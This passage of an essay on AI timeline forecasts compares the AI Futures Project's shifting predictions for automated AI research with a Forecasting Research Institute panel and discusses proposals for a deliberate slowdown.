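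They tried the same thing with a more cautious economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, algorithmic progress sustains itself only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 17 per cent, and Cunningham's team had estimated about 9 per cent. With the gain from better experiments included, progress becomes self-sustaining under most of their assumptions, provided AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the research budget, this happens only under the more favourable half of the assumptions, and it doesn't happen at all if experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. A few tasks that still need humans could therefore change the date considerably.

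### How the group's forecasts moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research during 2027. Even then, it was faster than its authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing, and suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of the possibilities. The forecasts since then have moved in both directions:

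| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | An intelligence explosion in 2028 (Kokotajlo), or between the later 2020s and early 2030s (others) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
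| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 (all authors) |

The figures for December and early 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last change is bigger than it looks, because replacing the best researchers is harder than replacing software engineers. In August even Kokotajlo gave only a 50 per cent chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would go beyond human-level AGI.

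METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In their calculation, progress has become roughly 90 per cent faster than before, and attributing 80 per cent of that increase to AI gives a speed-up of about 70 per cent. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

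They then extended the trend in several ways to forecast when AI could replace the best researchers. Extrapolating AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their detailed model that matched the speed-up of 1.7, the median was February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

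These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most rely on data from one company over about a year, and several rely on the 1.7 figure itself. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate, and AI again accounts for 80 per cent, the speed-up is only about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers whose estimates the group uses, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so a speed-up of about 1.3 wouldn't justify much change. When something appears to happen that a model put at less than 4 per cent, forecasters have reason to doubt the model as well as to update its inputs. The group looked for the cause of its error and reached no strong conclusion.

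A critic at Second Thoughts had earlier complained that the group's record looked better than it was. The group scored reality as moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, but the critic pointed out that this figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI's uplift to research was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. A reply noted that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. In November the group estimated that the uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate may have moved from far behind to well ahead within months because the uplift is growing extremely fast or because it is very hard to measure, and the evidence so far is consistent with some of each.

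### A panel that expects 2050

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's experts gave a median date of 2050, and its superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047. These dates are about twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's.

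The two groups were forecasting different things, which explains only part of the gap between their forecasts. An AI that can replace AI researchers might still be a poor lawyer, so such an AI could easily come years before the panel's milestone. But the AI Futures Project also gives substantial odds to AI beating *top* experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which in most occupations is a higher standard than the panel's. The panel's milestone is harder in another way because it covers "every" occupation, so a single one that is difficult to automate could delay it.

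The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment, and some members would probably give earlier dates now. But Kokotajlo already expected full coding automation in 2028 when the panel was answering, so most of the gap between his forecast and the panel's existed before the new evidence.

The rest of the disagreement probably comes from different views of the bottlenecks. Someone who expects AI research to speed itself up will think that the remaining problems in law, medicine and engineering will be solved soon after AI can do the research. Someone else may think that each occupation needs its own data, gathered slowly from real cases, and that faster algorithms can't replace it. The first person can expect today's agents to lead to AGI in two years, while the second expects it to take decades even if AI research is fully automated in 2027. A superforecaster's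 record is of limited help in choosing between these views, because nobody has a record of forecasting research that speeds itself up.

### Deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. Goertzel's forecasts were also conditional, but his condition was that somebody would pay for the work. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance that it arrives by then is 42 per cent. If governments impose a slowdown, nobody will be able to score the original forecast.

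By late 2026, slowing AI development was a serious political proposal. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for a slowdown that month. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

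Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies write rules that suit them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

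A fixed wait for each new generation of models would slow progress proportionally more as research became faster. If a generation takes six months to build, a 90-day wait stretches this to nine months, and four generations take three years instead of two. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the same wait makes each generation take four times as long. The delay would be smaller if researchers kept working with the older model during the wait.

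How much a slowdown delays AGI also depends on who slows down. If only American companies do, AGI can't come much later than when the best foreign laboratory would have built it. That laboratory might be slower without new American models and papers to learn from, but it could also catch up by stealing them.
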